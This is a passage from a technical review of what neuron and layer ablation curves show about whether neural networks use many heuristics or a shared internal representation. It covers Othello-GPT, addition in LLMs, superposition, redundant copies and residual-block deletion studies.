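| Effect on the legal move | First pattern present | Only the control pattern present |
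|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit, all 60 squares | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Same measure, 48 squares outside the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |
| Fall in the accuracy of legal moves, all 60 squares | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

The paper's abstract describes the damage as 5 to 10 times stronger for the targeted pattern. That holds for severe losses outside the centre of the board, but the average fall in probability was only about twice as large. The neurons therefore also contribute where their pattern is absent, and the model still predicts most moves without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found. An accuracy curve would have shown a fall of about half a point here, but not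 the difference between the patterns.

A 2025 bachelor's thesis tested the rule hypothesis more harshly and got a negative result. It proposed rules for flipping discs, each defined by a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip, and matched neurons to these rules by their average activation. For each move, it kept only the neurons matched to the rules that applied and mean-ablated the rest. If the rules were right, the remaining neurons should have flipped the correct discs in the internal board. They did no better than ablating all the neurons, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that the test removed few of them.

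The thesis treats this as mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. It covered only one family of rules, and its author allowed for an undetected bug. Also, Oskin found that results depend most on the replacement value when a few components are kept and the rest are removed. The thesis's negative result is compatible with the pattern neurons, because the result concerns how the network updates the board, while the neurons mostly concern how it gets legal moves from the board.

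These studies of Othello-GPT all base their conclusions on comparisons of particular inputs and particular neurons. None of them uses a gradual ablation curve as evidence of heuristics, so citing them does not support that inference.

### Addition as rotation

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp.

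Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers using an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues also analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

On this account, the models represent a number as a position on four clock faces with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, and as a point on a straight line for its size. For 27, the hands point to 1, 2, 7 and 27. To add 35, the model turns each hand by the amount for 35, and the hands end at 0, 2, 2 and 62, which together represent 62. Several faces are useful because one is imprecise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when the right answer is 13, a single face also gives high scores to 12 and 14. A face with two marks separates 13 from both neighbours because it distinguishes odd from even.

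Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running GPT-J on one sum and inserting the activations for a different first number. At the most effective layer, the real activations raised the logit of the answer for the inserted number by 8.34. Nine-term reconstructions from the clock faces and the line raised it by 7.21, and nine general-purpose directions fitted to the same data raised it by 6.13. In a separate test, they kept 1% of the model's neurons and mean-ablated the rest, and the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The inputs to those neurons varied periodically with the two numbers and their sum, mostly with the same four periods.

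The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires when the first number leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5 is a remainder heuristic in one account, while in the other it responds to a position on a clock face with five marks. The accounts differ on whether the outputs of such neurons combine into one representation of the sum that later layers use. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J mostly build this representation and layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles, and they say the clock method could be one of several that the models use. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B.

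In that model, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*) found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that fall into separate groups by period. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on the clock face, with a length set by its activation, and the group's arrows add up to one that points to the answer. Zeroing the 28 neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the rest of the layer instead left it at 86%.

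The same neurons also work on calendar questions. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Using one sum for several tasks looks more like a shared internal description than a separate set of rules for each task. Yet each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern and contributes only a small part of that description. Zeroing the two neurons that track whether a number is odd or even shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which is the kind of partial, specific failure one might expect of heuristics.

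### When a list of rules is one algorithm

A reader of the 2024 Othello project raised a more general objection to the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. Some circuits add numbers of any length in a fixed number of steps by doing many small operations at once. Someone who inspected one gate would see a simple logical check on a few digits and no sign of addition. The parallel checks in Othello-GPT, described in the first section, could likewise be parts of an algorithm. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If so, the rules may be one algorithm that the network carries out in parallel.

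The patterns for legal moves pass this test. A single rule generates them: from any square, in any of the eight directions, one or more of the opponent's discs must be followed by one of the player's own. The board has room for 336 horizontal, 336 vertical and 364 diagonal patterns, which add up to the 1,036 that the project listed. A complete set of perfect pattern neurons would therefore be the rules of Othello written out case by case.

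The network's actual set of rules is less regular. Its best neurons covered three quarters of the patterns, and training did not directly reward it for treating equivalent patterns alike. The rules that build the board are harder to compress because some, like the A4 rule, are only usually right and depend on later corrections. The 2024 project left a hand-written reconstruction of the network from its rules as future work, and that reconstruction could show how short the description can get. An ablation curve can't show this, because removing a neuron does the same damage whether or not a one-sentence description could generate its rule.

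## How one state stored in superposition loses accuracy when neurons are removed

The hundred independent heuristics in the previous section kept almost all of their accuracy until three quarters of them were removed. A single internal state can follow the same curve if the network spreads each part of the state over all the neurons and stores many parts on top of one another, an arrangement called superposition.

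### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the disc on B4 is the opponent's". If each feature had its own neuron, a layer of *n* neurons could hold *n* features. A network can instead give each feature a pattern of activations across all the neurons. When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of their patterns. To read one feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching entry of that feature's pattern and sums the products.

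If two patterns are perpendicular, reading one picks up nothing of the other. A layer of *n* neurons can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular patterns, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses nearly perpendicular patterns can store far more features than it has neurons, but reading one feature then also picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference is tolerable when few features are active at once.

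*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one neuron represents two features. The neuron's activation is the first feature minus the second, so its sign shows which one is present. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. If each is independently present on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000.

The idea of distributed patterns is old, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first showed clearly that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage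 and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far these results applied to real networks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Many neurons in these models respond to several unrelated features, but Shi and colleagues point out that this has other explanations. If two features have perpendicular patterns at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the patterns don't overlap. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the evidence for superposition as indirect. It rests mainly on the success of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of directions, with only a few active at a time. Such methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

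*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the matrix that turns a model's final activations into logits, which has one row for each token. In four families of open models, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width, as it would for random directions. However, the rows for more than 50,000 tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, so this doesn't show that the features inside the network overlap too.

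### Deriving the curve

Suppose each feature has a pattern of *n* entries, each +1/√*n* or −1/√*n* with a random sign. The feature being read, such as the colour of one square, is +1 or −1, and *m* other features are active with the same strength. The later layer is right if its sum has the same sign as the feature.

Now set all but *k* neurons to zero. Each remaining neuron adds 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1/*n* to the signal, which is therefore *k*/*n*. Each of the *m* other features adds +1/*n* or −1/*n* at each remaining neuron, with equal probability. These *mk* terms average zero, and each has a variance of 1/*n*², so the variance of the interference is *mk*/*n*². Its standard deviation is √(*mk*)/*n*, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

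(*k*/*n*) / (√(*mk*)/*n*) = √(*k*/*m*).

If the interference follows a normal distribution, accuracy is Φ(√(*k*/*m*)), which does not depend on the number of neurons the layer started with. With *n* = 100 and *m* = 4, accuracy is Φ(0.5√*k*), and the curve is as follows.

| Neurons left (*k*) | Signal | Standard deviation of interference | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5.0 | about 100% |
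| 25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 99.4% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 97.7% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 93.3% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 69.1% |

The ratios and accuracies match those of the hundred independent heuristics because the calculation is the same. Each neuron contributes an average of 1/*n* towards the right answer, with a standard deviation of √*m*/*n*, so it behaves like a vote with μ/σ = 1/√*m*. The pattern of failures across inputs also matches, because non-overlapping sets of neurons pick up nearly independent interference. So although network B failed on the same hard inputs every time, a shared state doesn't have to.

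The normal approximation is poor when very few neurons are left, because the interference can take only a few values. With two neurons left, the interference exactly cancels the signal in 22% of cases. The true accuracy is 64% if these ties count as errors and 75% if a coin toss breaks them, compared with 76% from the formula.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derived the same ratio for memories that store a sequence of symbols by adding up a random pattern for each. With *N* neurons and *M* stored symbols, the ratio is √(*N*/*M*) when *M* is large, and the predicted accuracies closely matched their simulations. Training the patterns instead of choosing them at random brought no improvement, which suggests that the random signs in the derivation aren't an especially unfavourable choice.

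The curve also depends on how much of the state a prediction needs. Reading the sign of one feature with 99% accuracy takes about 5.4 neurons for each interfering feature. Picking the right symbol out of 27 candidates with the same accuracy takes about 23 neurons for each stored symbol, according to one of Frady and colleagues' approximations.

Reading the whole board correctly is harder still. Suppose 1,600 neurons store the contents of all 64 squares at once, and errors on different squares are independent. The chance of reading every square correctly is about 99% with half the neurons left, two thirds with a quarter left, and under 10% with an eighth left. With an eighth left, each square is still read correctly about 96% of the time. Accuracy on the whole board therefore collapses while accuracy on single squares declines gradually, even though both depend on the same state.

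Accuracy also depends on the value that replaces each removed activation. Activations in this layer average zero, so zero and mean ablation are the same. Resample ablation substitutes activations from another input, which adds interference. If that input has five different features active, accuracy with 25 of 100 neurons left is about 87%, compared with 99.4% under zero ablation.

### Distributed patterns without superposition

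A gradual curve doesn't even require more features than neurons. A layer of 100 neurons can hold 100 perpendicular patterns with entries of +1/10 and −1/10. While the layer is intact, there is no interference at all, because the positive and negative products cancel exactly. Ablation removes some of these products, and the rest no longer cancel. For a random set of *k* neurons, the ratio becomes

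√(*k*(*n* − 1) / (*m*(*n* − *k*))).

When four other features are active, accuracy is 99.8% with 25 neurons left, 98.5% with 16 and 94.1% with nine. These figures are within about a percentage point of those for superposition, so even a precisely measured curve would be weak evidence of whether the features outnumber the neurons. The shape of the curve depends instead on each feature being spread over many neurons and sharing them with other features.

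According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), early work on neural networks often disabled units at random and found "graceful degradation", a gradual decline in performance as damage accumulates. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that many random subsets of a layer's neurons in an image classifier do about as well as the whole layer on a range of new tasks. Those tests involved training a new readout for each subset, which an ablation experiment doesn't do, so they measure the information left in the neurons more than the network's ability to use it.

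### Why removals add up

No neuron in this layer holds a rule, and removing any half of the neurons halves the signal of every feature in the superposed state. In the arithmetic heuristics of Llama3-8B, by contrast, disabling one type of neuron mostly hurt the prompts that its rule covered.

Ablating single neurons could still make the layer look specialised. With four other features active, a neuron's contribution on a given input ranges from −3/*n* to +5/*n*. About 31% of neurons push the readout the wrong way, so removing one of them improves the answer. Which neurons help depends on the other active features, so a researcher would find that different neurons matter on different inputs, as they would with a collection of rules.

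The layer also passes a test that seems to favour heuristics. If the logit margin is a weighted sum of the activations, as it is under a linear readout, then

margin = the sum of *v*ᵢ*h*ᵢ over the neurons *i* in *S*,

where *h*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *v*ᵢ its weight. Zeroing neuron *i* lowers the margin by *v*ᵢ*h*ᵢ whether or not other neurons are missing. If removing one neuron costs 0.03 and removing another costs 0.05, removing both costs 0.08. On average, the margin therefore falls in a straight line as neurons disappear, exactly as it does for independent votes.

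*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses this kind of additivity to predict the effects of ablation. It assigns each component a score on a given input and predicts the output after any joint ablation by adding up the scores of the components that remain. Nonlinear interactions in the network could make these predictions fail. Where the predictions are accurate, they show that the components' outputs reach the margin through an approximately linear path. One state with a linear readout meets this condition exactly, so accurate predictions don't show that the components act independently.

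Superposition describes how a network stores features, whatever those features represent. The output of a heuristic, such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180", could be one of the superposed features. A network might therefore be an ensemble of heuristics even if no neuron is dedicated to one rule.

### Normalisation after the ablated layer

Real networks depart from the derivation in several ways. For example, transformers rescale each token's list of numbers to a standard size before a later block uses it. This multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Accuracy doesn't change either if the readout depends only on a sign.

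The margin does change. If the ablated layer supplies everything the next block reads, the length of its activation vector shrinks in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Restoring that length changes the signal from *k*/*n* to √(*k*/*n*). With a quarter of the neurons left, the average margin is half its original value instead of a quarter, and the margin follows a curve above the original straight line. The effects of removing neurons also stop being additive, because each removal changes the factor that rescales all the other neurons.

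Normalisation matters more when a later neuron has a fixed threshold. Suppose the neuron should fire when a feature is present, and it fires if the readout exceeds half the full signal. With *n* = 100 and *m* = 4 again, the results without and with normalisation are as follows.

| Neurons left | Neuron fires when it should, no normalisation | Neuron fires when it should, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
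| 100 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 85% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 50% |

Without normalisation, the neuron stops detecting the feature once the signal falls below the threshold, even though the ratio is still 2.5 with 25 neurons left. This is the sudden collapse that people expect of a world model. Normalisation delays the collapse and makes it more gradual. It probably has a weaker effect in a transformer than in this example, because it rescales the running total of all layers, and damage to one layer may hardly change the length of that total.

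### Error correction in later layers

A network that computes with superposed features must suppress interference, or small errors would build up from layer to layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for signs of this suppression in six language models. They rotated the activations at an early layer by increasing angles towards a chosen direction, and found that small rotations had little effect on the activations near the end of the network.

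They then compared directions that probably correspond to features with mixtures of two such directions. To get a feature direction, they subtracted the average activations on prompts such as "She ran home" from those on matched prompts such as "He ran home". After adjusting for the models' sensitivity to each direction separately, they found that the models responded more readily to single feature directions than to mixtures. They summarized the comparison as an exponent, which is 2 if the models respond equally readily to both and higher if they respond more readily to single directions. The exponent averaged 2.42 for the feature directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for random controls. In a small network with known features, it was between 3 and 3.4.

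One would expect this result if later layers filter out interference and let real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that the models may have learned to be robust, or that later layers may push unusual activations back towards the range seen in training. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found a similar recovery, in which a vector injected into the activations faded over the following layers.

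Under any of these interpretations, the margin would stay flat while the interference is small enough for later layers to correct, then fall more steeply once it is too large. Correction can't recover a feature whose sign is already wrong, so it would have little effect on accuracy for a question about a single feature. It would help predictions that combine many feature readings, because the small errors in each would no longer add up. Correction also makes the effects of removals non-additive, since two removals that are harmless separately can together cause more interference than later layers can correct. It differs from self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of a particular earlier one.

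### Features that are not spread evenly

The derivation assumes that every feature uses all the neurons equally. If each feature instead uses only ten of the 100 neurons, a random ablation can remove all ten. This happens to fewer than 0.1% of features with 50 neurons left, about 5% with 25 left and 33% with ten left. The remaining neurons carry no information about these lost features, so accuracy falls sooner than √(*k*/*m*) predicts. If each feature uses only one neuron, the share of features that survive is *k*/*n*, and the curve becomes a straight line.

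Features can also differ in strength. In Liu and colleagues' small trained networks, frequent features had longer patterns that overlapped less, while rare features had shorter patterns that overlapped more. If half the test inputs depend on a feature 1.5 times as strong as in the derivation and half on one 0.5 times as strong, with the same interference, accuracy is 94.7% with 25 neurons left and 92.0% with 16. When all features are equally strong, it is 99.4% and 97.7%. The curve starts to fall earlier and falls more gradually, as it did for weaker or more specialised heuristics. Most of the early errors come from inputs that depend on the weaker feature, so the same network would look more fragile on a test set with more rare cases.

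## Copies and repeated refinements of one representation

A network can make a state more robust to ablation by storing it more than once, as well as by spreading it over many neurons. Several neurons may carry the same value, or several layers may each estimate it. The ablation curve then depends on how later layers read the copies, whether the copies share errors, and how many separate variables the state contains.

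### Exact copies, noisy copies and many copied variables

Suppose that *c* components carry exactly the same value and that later layers need only one of them. If nothing else in the network matters, accuracy stays at 100% until a researcher removes the last copy, then collapses. This is the plateau and cliff that people expect of a world model. If the copies are among many other components, average accuracy after randomly removing a fraction *f* of all components is about 1 − *f*ᶜ, as it was for the three critical components in the second section. With ten copies, average accuracy is 99.9% after removing half the components and 65% after removing nine tenths.

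The plateau is much shorter if each copy needs several neurons. Suppose there are ten copies of ten neurons each, and losing any one neuron ruins a copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is about 99% with 10% of the neurons removed, 68% with 20% removed and 25% with 30% removed. Both examples store the state ten times, but this curve drops steeply long before half the neurons are gone.

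The copies may also be noisy. If their errors are independent and a later layer adds up the remaining copies, accuracy follows the square-root law for independent votes, and the spread between runs and the straight-line fall in the margin also match that case. Copies made from one earlier computation probably share its mistakes, and then the accuracy curve flattens as it does for correlated votes.

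Finally, the state may consist of many variables with a few copies each. If an Othello network stored a copy of each of the 64 squares in each of three neurons, randomly removing a fraction *f* of the neurons would leave about 1 − *f*³ of the squares readable. The table below also gives the chance of reading all three squares in the shortest pattern that makes a move legal: an empty square, an opponent's disc and one of the player's own.

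| Neurons removed | Squares with a copy left | All three squares readable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 67.0% |
| 80% | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 2.0% |

The middle column is also the average curve for one variable with three copies, but the individual runs differ. With half the neurons removed, accuracy on the single variable is either perfect or zero, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. With 64 variables, the standard deviation of the share of readable squares is only 3 or 4 points, so every run looks like the smooth average. A low spread between runs therefore rules out a single variable with three exact copies, but it can't distinguish a board from 64 separate rules with three copies each, which would produce the same numbers.

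### Redundant neurons in wide image classifiers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found something close to noisy copies in trained networks. They studied the last hidden layer, from which a network computes its answer, in three image classifiers. One judged whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the other two sorted small photographs into ten categories (the CIFAR10 dataset) or 100 (CIFAR100). The layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons. For each group size, the researchers drew 500 random groups of neurons. They kept one group at a time, set the rest of the layer to zero and measured the error on new images without retraining.

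They compared each error with that of an ensemble of 20 full-width networks, which approximates the lowest error this design can reach. Above a certain group size, the excess over the ensemble's error fell as the inverse square root of the group size, so a group four times as large had half the excess. Below that size, the excess fell faster as neurons were added. The threshold was about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR10 and 200 for CIFAR100. A group of the threshold size also classified nearly all the training images correctly. Each layer therefore had room for five to ten separate groups that could each do the layer's job.

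Next, Doimo and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole layer's activations from a group of its neurons, using a weighted sum of the group's activations for each neuron. For groups above the threshold size, the reconstruction explained almost all the variance, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. For smaller groups, the errors were large and correlated because the group lacked some features entirely. They concluded that large groups act as independent estimates of the same features, and that adding neurons improves the result as repeating a measurement does.

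The −1/2 power is fairly weak evidence on its own. Averaging makes the noise in an estimate fall at that rate, but the share of wrong answers need not fall in proportion to the noise. Doimo and colleagues cite work on networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), in which the excess error fell as the −1 power of the width. The reconstruction is better evidence, because a tenth of the neurons couldn't predict the rest if every neuron in the layer held a different rule.

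Even so, copies in this layer reveal little about how the network reached its answer. The layer comes just before the output, so it may contain little more than the category. By one measure, its representations of the images varied along only 2, 12 and 14 dimensions in the three networks. If earlier layers had applied hundreds of heuristics and added up their votes, the last layer could still hold many noisy copies of the totals.

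The copies also appeared only under certain conditions. A network trained on CIFAR10 without weight decay didn't develop them, and neither did networks whose training stopped before they fitted the training images perfectly. Doimo and colleagues also found no copies in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. Even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer, the network got about 8% of its training images wrong, and the reconstruction errors stayed correlated. Large language models don't fit their training text perfectly either, so the finding of copies may not carry over to them.

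*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* trained new readouts on random subsets of a layer's neurons and found that the amount of redundancy depends on the task. Any count of the copies in a layer therefore has to specify what is being copied. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a readout from a random 20% of the last hidden layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10. A researcher who accepts 90% of the full layer's performance could discard 90% of the neurons for CIFAR10, 50% for CIFAR100 and only 20% for a task with 102 kinds of flower.

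The same experiments make it hard to distinguish copies from distributed patterns. Once *k* was large enough, *k* randomly chosen neurons did about as well as the *k* directions along which the whole layer's activations vary most. A few features spread over many neurons would produce this result even if no two neurons were alike. Performance also barely changed from one random group to another, which suggests that the redundancy extends through the whole layer and is not limited to a few neurons.

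### Deleting layers from residual networks

Researchers have already had a version of this dispute, about whole layers. In a residual network, each block reads a running total, computes a correction and adds it to the total:

*y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ₋₁ + *f*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₋₁).

Transformers use the same design. Deleting block *i* means leaving out *f*ᵢ, so that the total passes through unchanged.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from a 54-block, 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR10. Deleting any one block had no noticeable effect on accuracy, except for the few blocks that reduce the image resolution, where accuracy fell modestly. They also deleted layers from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer replaces the previous layer's output. Deleting any one of its layers reduced accuracy to chance.

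They then deleted up to 20 random blocks at once and, in a separate test, swapped random pairs of blocks. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions and with the amount of reordering. They argue that these networks behave like ensembles, because an ensemble's accuracy also depends smoothly on its number of members.

Veit and colleagues propose paths as the members of the ensemble. At each block, a signal can go through *f*ᵢ or skip it, so a network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper gives a millionth, apparently a slip). They also measured how strongly paths of different lengths affect training, and found that almost all the effect came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. By their formula, deleting ten blocks leaves 34% of the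 paths through five blocks, 10% of those through ten and 1.5% of those through 17.

Accuracy fell "smoothly" but substantially. The intact network misclassified about 6% of images, and with ten blocks deleted it misclassified about 20%. Veit and colleagues describe the loss as slight up to ten deletions and severe at 20, so the curve bends. An ensemble could produce such a bend, as the hundred independent heuristics did, but so could copies of one state.

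### One estimate refined many times

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed another explanation for the same experiments. They group the blocks into stages within which the total keeps the same format. The first block of a stage produces a rough estimate of a representation, and the later blocks refine it without changing what it represents. For example, if a stage detects simple shapes, all its blocks work on simple shapes.

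On this account, deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same representation, so the next block can still do nearly the same job. This is also why blocks within a stage are partly interchangeable. But a VGG layer produces a new kind of representation, so deleting it gives the next layer an input it can't use.

The two accounts agree about nearly every deletion experiment.

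| Experiment | Prediction from many paths | Prediction from refinement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a VGG layer | Collapse, because the only path is gone | Collapse, because the next layer gets the wrong kind of input | Collapse |
| Delete one residual block | Small loss, because half the paths remain | Small loss, because the estimate is only a little rougher | Almost no loss |
| Delete many random blocks | Gradually growing loss | Gradually growing loss | Gradually growing loss |
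| Swap blocks within a stage | Gradual loss as untrained paths replace trained ones | Moderate loss, because the blocks do similar work | Gradually growing loss |
| Delete a block that changes the format | Same loss as for other blocks, because it also removes half the paths | Larger loss, because the block begins a new representation | Modest loss, but larger than for other blocks |

Only the last row distinguishes the two accounts, and it slightly favours refinement. Someone who prefers the paths account could reply that some paths matter more than others.

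Greff and colleagues also tested their account directly. If every block in a stage estimates the same features, the average difference between an intermediate estimate and the true value should be zero. In a 50-layer network shown 5,000 ImageNet images, the average was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block, but blocks in the last stage underestimated the values.

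Independent votes would also pass this test. The true value is unknown, so a researcher would presumably use the stage's final output in its place. Suppose that each block adds an unrelated vote that averages zero over the images. The difference between the running total and the final total is then the sum of the remaining votes. That sum also averages zero, and its spread shrinks as fewer votes remain. The shrinking spread shows that the total is approaching its final value, which happens with any sum of small terms.

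Greff and colleagues also describe the nine image patches that most excited a particular unit in one network. After the first block, these were three light sources and six shiny highlights. After later blocks in the stage, eight of the nine were highlights, so the unit had become more selective for something it already responded to. They also cite networks whose blocks within a stage all share the same weights and that still perform nearly as well as ordinary ones. A stage that repeats one operation is hard to describe as a collection of different rules. But weight sharing forced those networks to repeat the operation, so they show that refinement can work, not that ordinary networks rely on it.

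Refinement also differs from copying in that a later block updates an estimate using what earlier blocks have added, so the blocks are not separate measurements. The estimate can be of anything, including the combined output of many heuristics. The refinement account describes how layers work together, and it is compatible with either a set of heuristics or a distributed world model.

### What the reviewers doubted

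In the published NIPS 2016 reviews of the paper by Veit and colleagues, several reviewers objected to the step from smooth curves to ensembles. One noted that the paper never defined "ensemble" and thought the evidence would support a weaker claim, that the networks "behave like" ensembles. An earlier version had said that they *are* exponential ensembles. Veit and colleagues used the weaker wording in the published title and thanked the reviewers in the acknowledgements for suggesting it.

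Another reviewer questioned the count of paths. The output of a network with two blocks is

*x* + *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x* + *f*₁(*x*)),

which has three terms. The last term splits into *f*₂(*x*) + *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)), giving four paths, only if *f*₂ is linear, and real blocks aren't. Without linearity, 54 blocks give 55 terms instead of 2⁵⁴. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) draws the same distinction between linear growth in general and exponential growth in linear networks.

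*On residual network depth* (2025) derives an exponentially large collection by a different method. It expands the network into a term that skips every block, then terms that pass through one block each, then terms for pairs of blocks, and so on. The higher terms involve derivatives of the blocks and are much harder to interpret, so most members of the collection are not small networks that could be run separately. The expansion gives the ensemble view a mathematical basis, but it applies to any residual network, whatever the network has learned, so it can't show that a particular network relies on independent rules.

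A third reviewer thought the deletion experiments had a simpler explanation, that each block's output is small compared with the total, and reported having confirmed this in separate experiments. Deleting a block that hardly changes the total has little effect, whatever the block computes. The reviewer also pointed out that nothing in the paper excluded an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all vote the same way. In this report's terms, the echo chamber is a set of exact copies, and the reviewer's objection is that a smooth curve could come from either these copies or a set of independent members.

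The question remains open. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) asks whether blocks and their interactions act as experts that matter only for certain inputs. If so, the inputs that fail would depend on which blocks were missing, as in network A. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers from language models and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. They proposed that both readings apply, with earlier layers gradually refining features and later ones combining predictions like an ensemble. If they are right, one ablation curve for the whole model mixes the effects of both.

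### Damage of the same size in the same place

The reviewer's explanation about small outputs suggests a control. If deleting a block hurts performance only because it shifts the total by a certain amount, a meaningless shift of the same size should hurt equally. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran this comparison on image classifiers. They tested MambaVision, which combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks that scan the parts of an image in order, and two models that use attention alone, Swin-T and DeiT-Small.

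Mean ablation of a block shifts the running total by the difference between the block's output and its average. Kousar and Zia also applied this shift with its values randomly shuffled across the channels, the separate entries of the total. The shuffled shift has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. They used ten shuffles for each block and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They call the extra damage from the real ablation, compared with the shuffled one, the content effect.

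To compare models, they also calculated a content share, which is 0 if shuffled shifts reproduce the damage of every block and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. The results for accuracy were as follows.

| Model | Average damage from one block | Largest content effect, either direction | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T (smallest version) | 0.34 points | 0.19 points | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
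| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 1.25 points | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 8.75 points | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, removing the attention block that looked most important reduced accuracy by 1.13 points, while a shuffled shift of the same size reduced it by 1.29. Ranking blocks by ablation damage would mainly measure how sensitive the network is at each position. Kousar and Zia add that small damage leaves little room for a content effect, and that MambaVision's content share is close to Swin-T's.

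Shuffled shifts can also do more damage than real ablations. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled shift caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of 1.4, probably because shuffling moves large values into channels where values are normally small. For MambaVision-T, a second control, which keeps every value in its channel and flips some signs at random, gave nearly the same pooled result as shuffling.

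Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Shuffling the shifts in the same blocks instead lowered it by 4.2 points, or by 7.8 when the blocks of a stage shared one shuffle, which preserves any tendency of their shifts to point the same way. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and the two kinds of shuffle lowered it by 1.3 and 1.8. So even when a whole group is removed, meaningless shifts account for a fifth to almost half of the damage. The rest depends on what the blocks computed, and most of it doesn't appear when blocks are removed one at a time.

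Copies would explain this pattern, because a network that stores the same information in several blocks loses it only when all of those blocks are removed. Repeated refinement would also explain it. Independent votes would too, because the hundred heuristics also lost little accuracy at first and then collapsed, even though none of them was a backup for another.

Pairs of blocks give slightly better evidence. Kousar and Zia tested all 66 pairs in MambaVision-T and found nine in which the joint damage significantly exceeded the sum of the separate damages. All nine consisted of two attention blocks or two Mamba blocks, and none of the 36 mixed pairs showed the effect. Votes added into one total should interact regardless of which kind of block they come from, so this suggests that blocks of the same kind share information. But for three of the four strongest pairs, shuffled shifts that pointed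 the same way reproduced nearly all of the extra damage. The kind of block is also correlated with depth, because the Mamba blocks always come first within each stage of MambaVision.

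## How dropout training and later compensation flatten the curve

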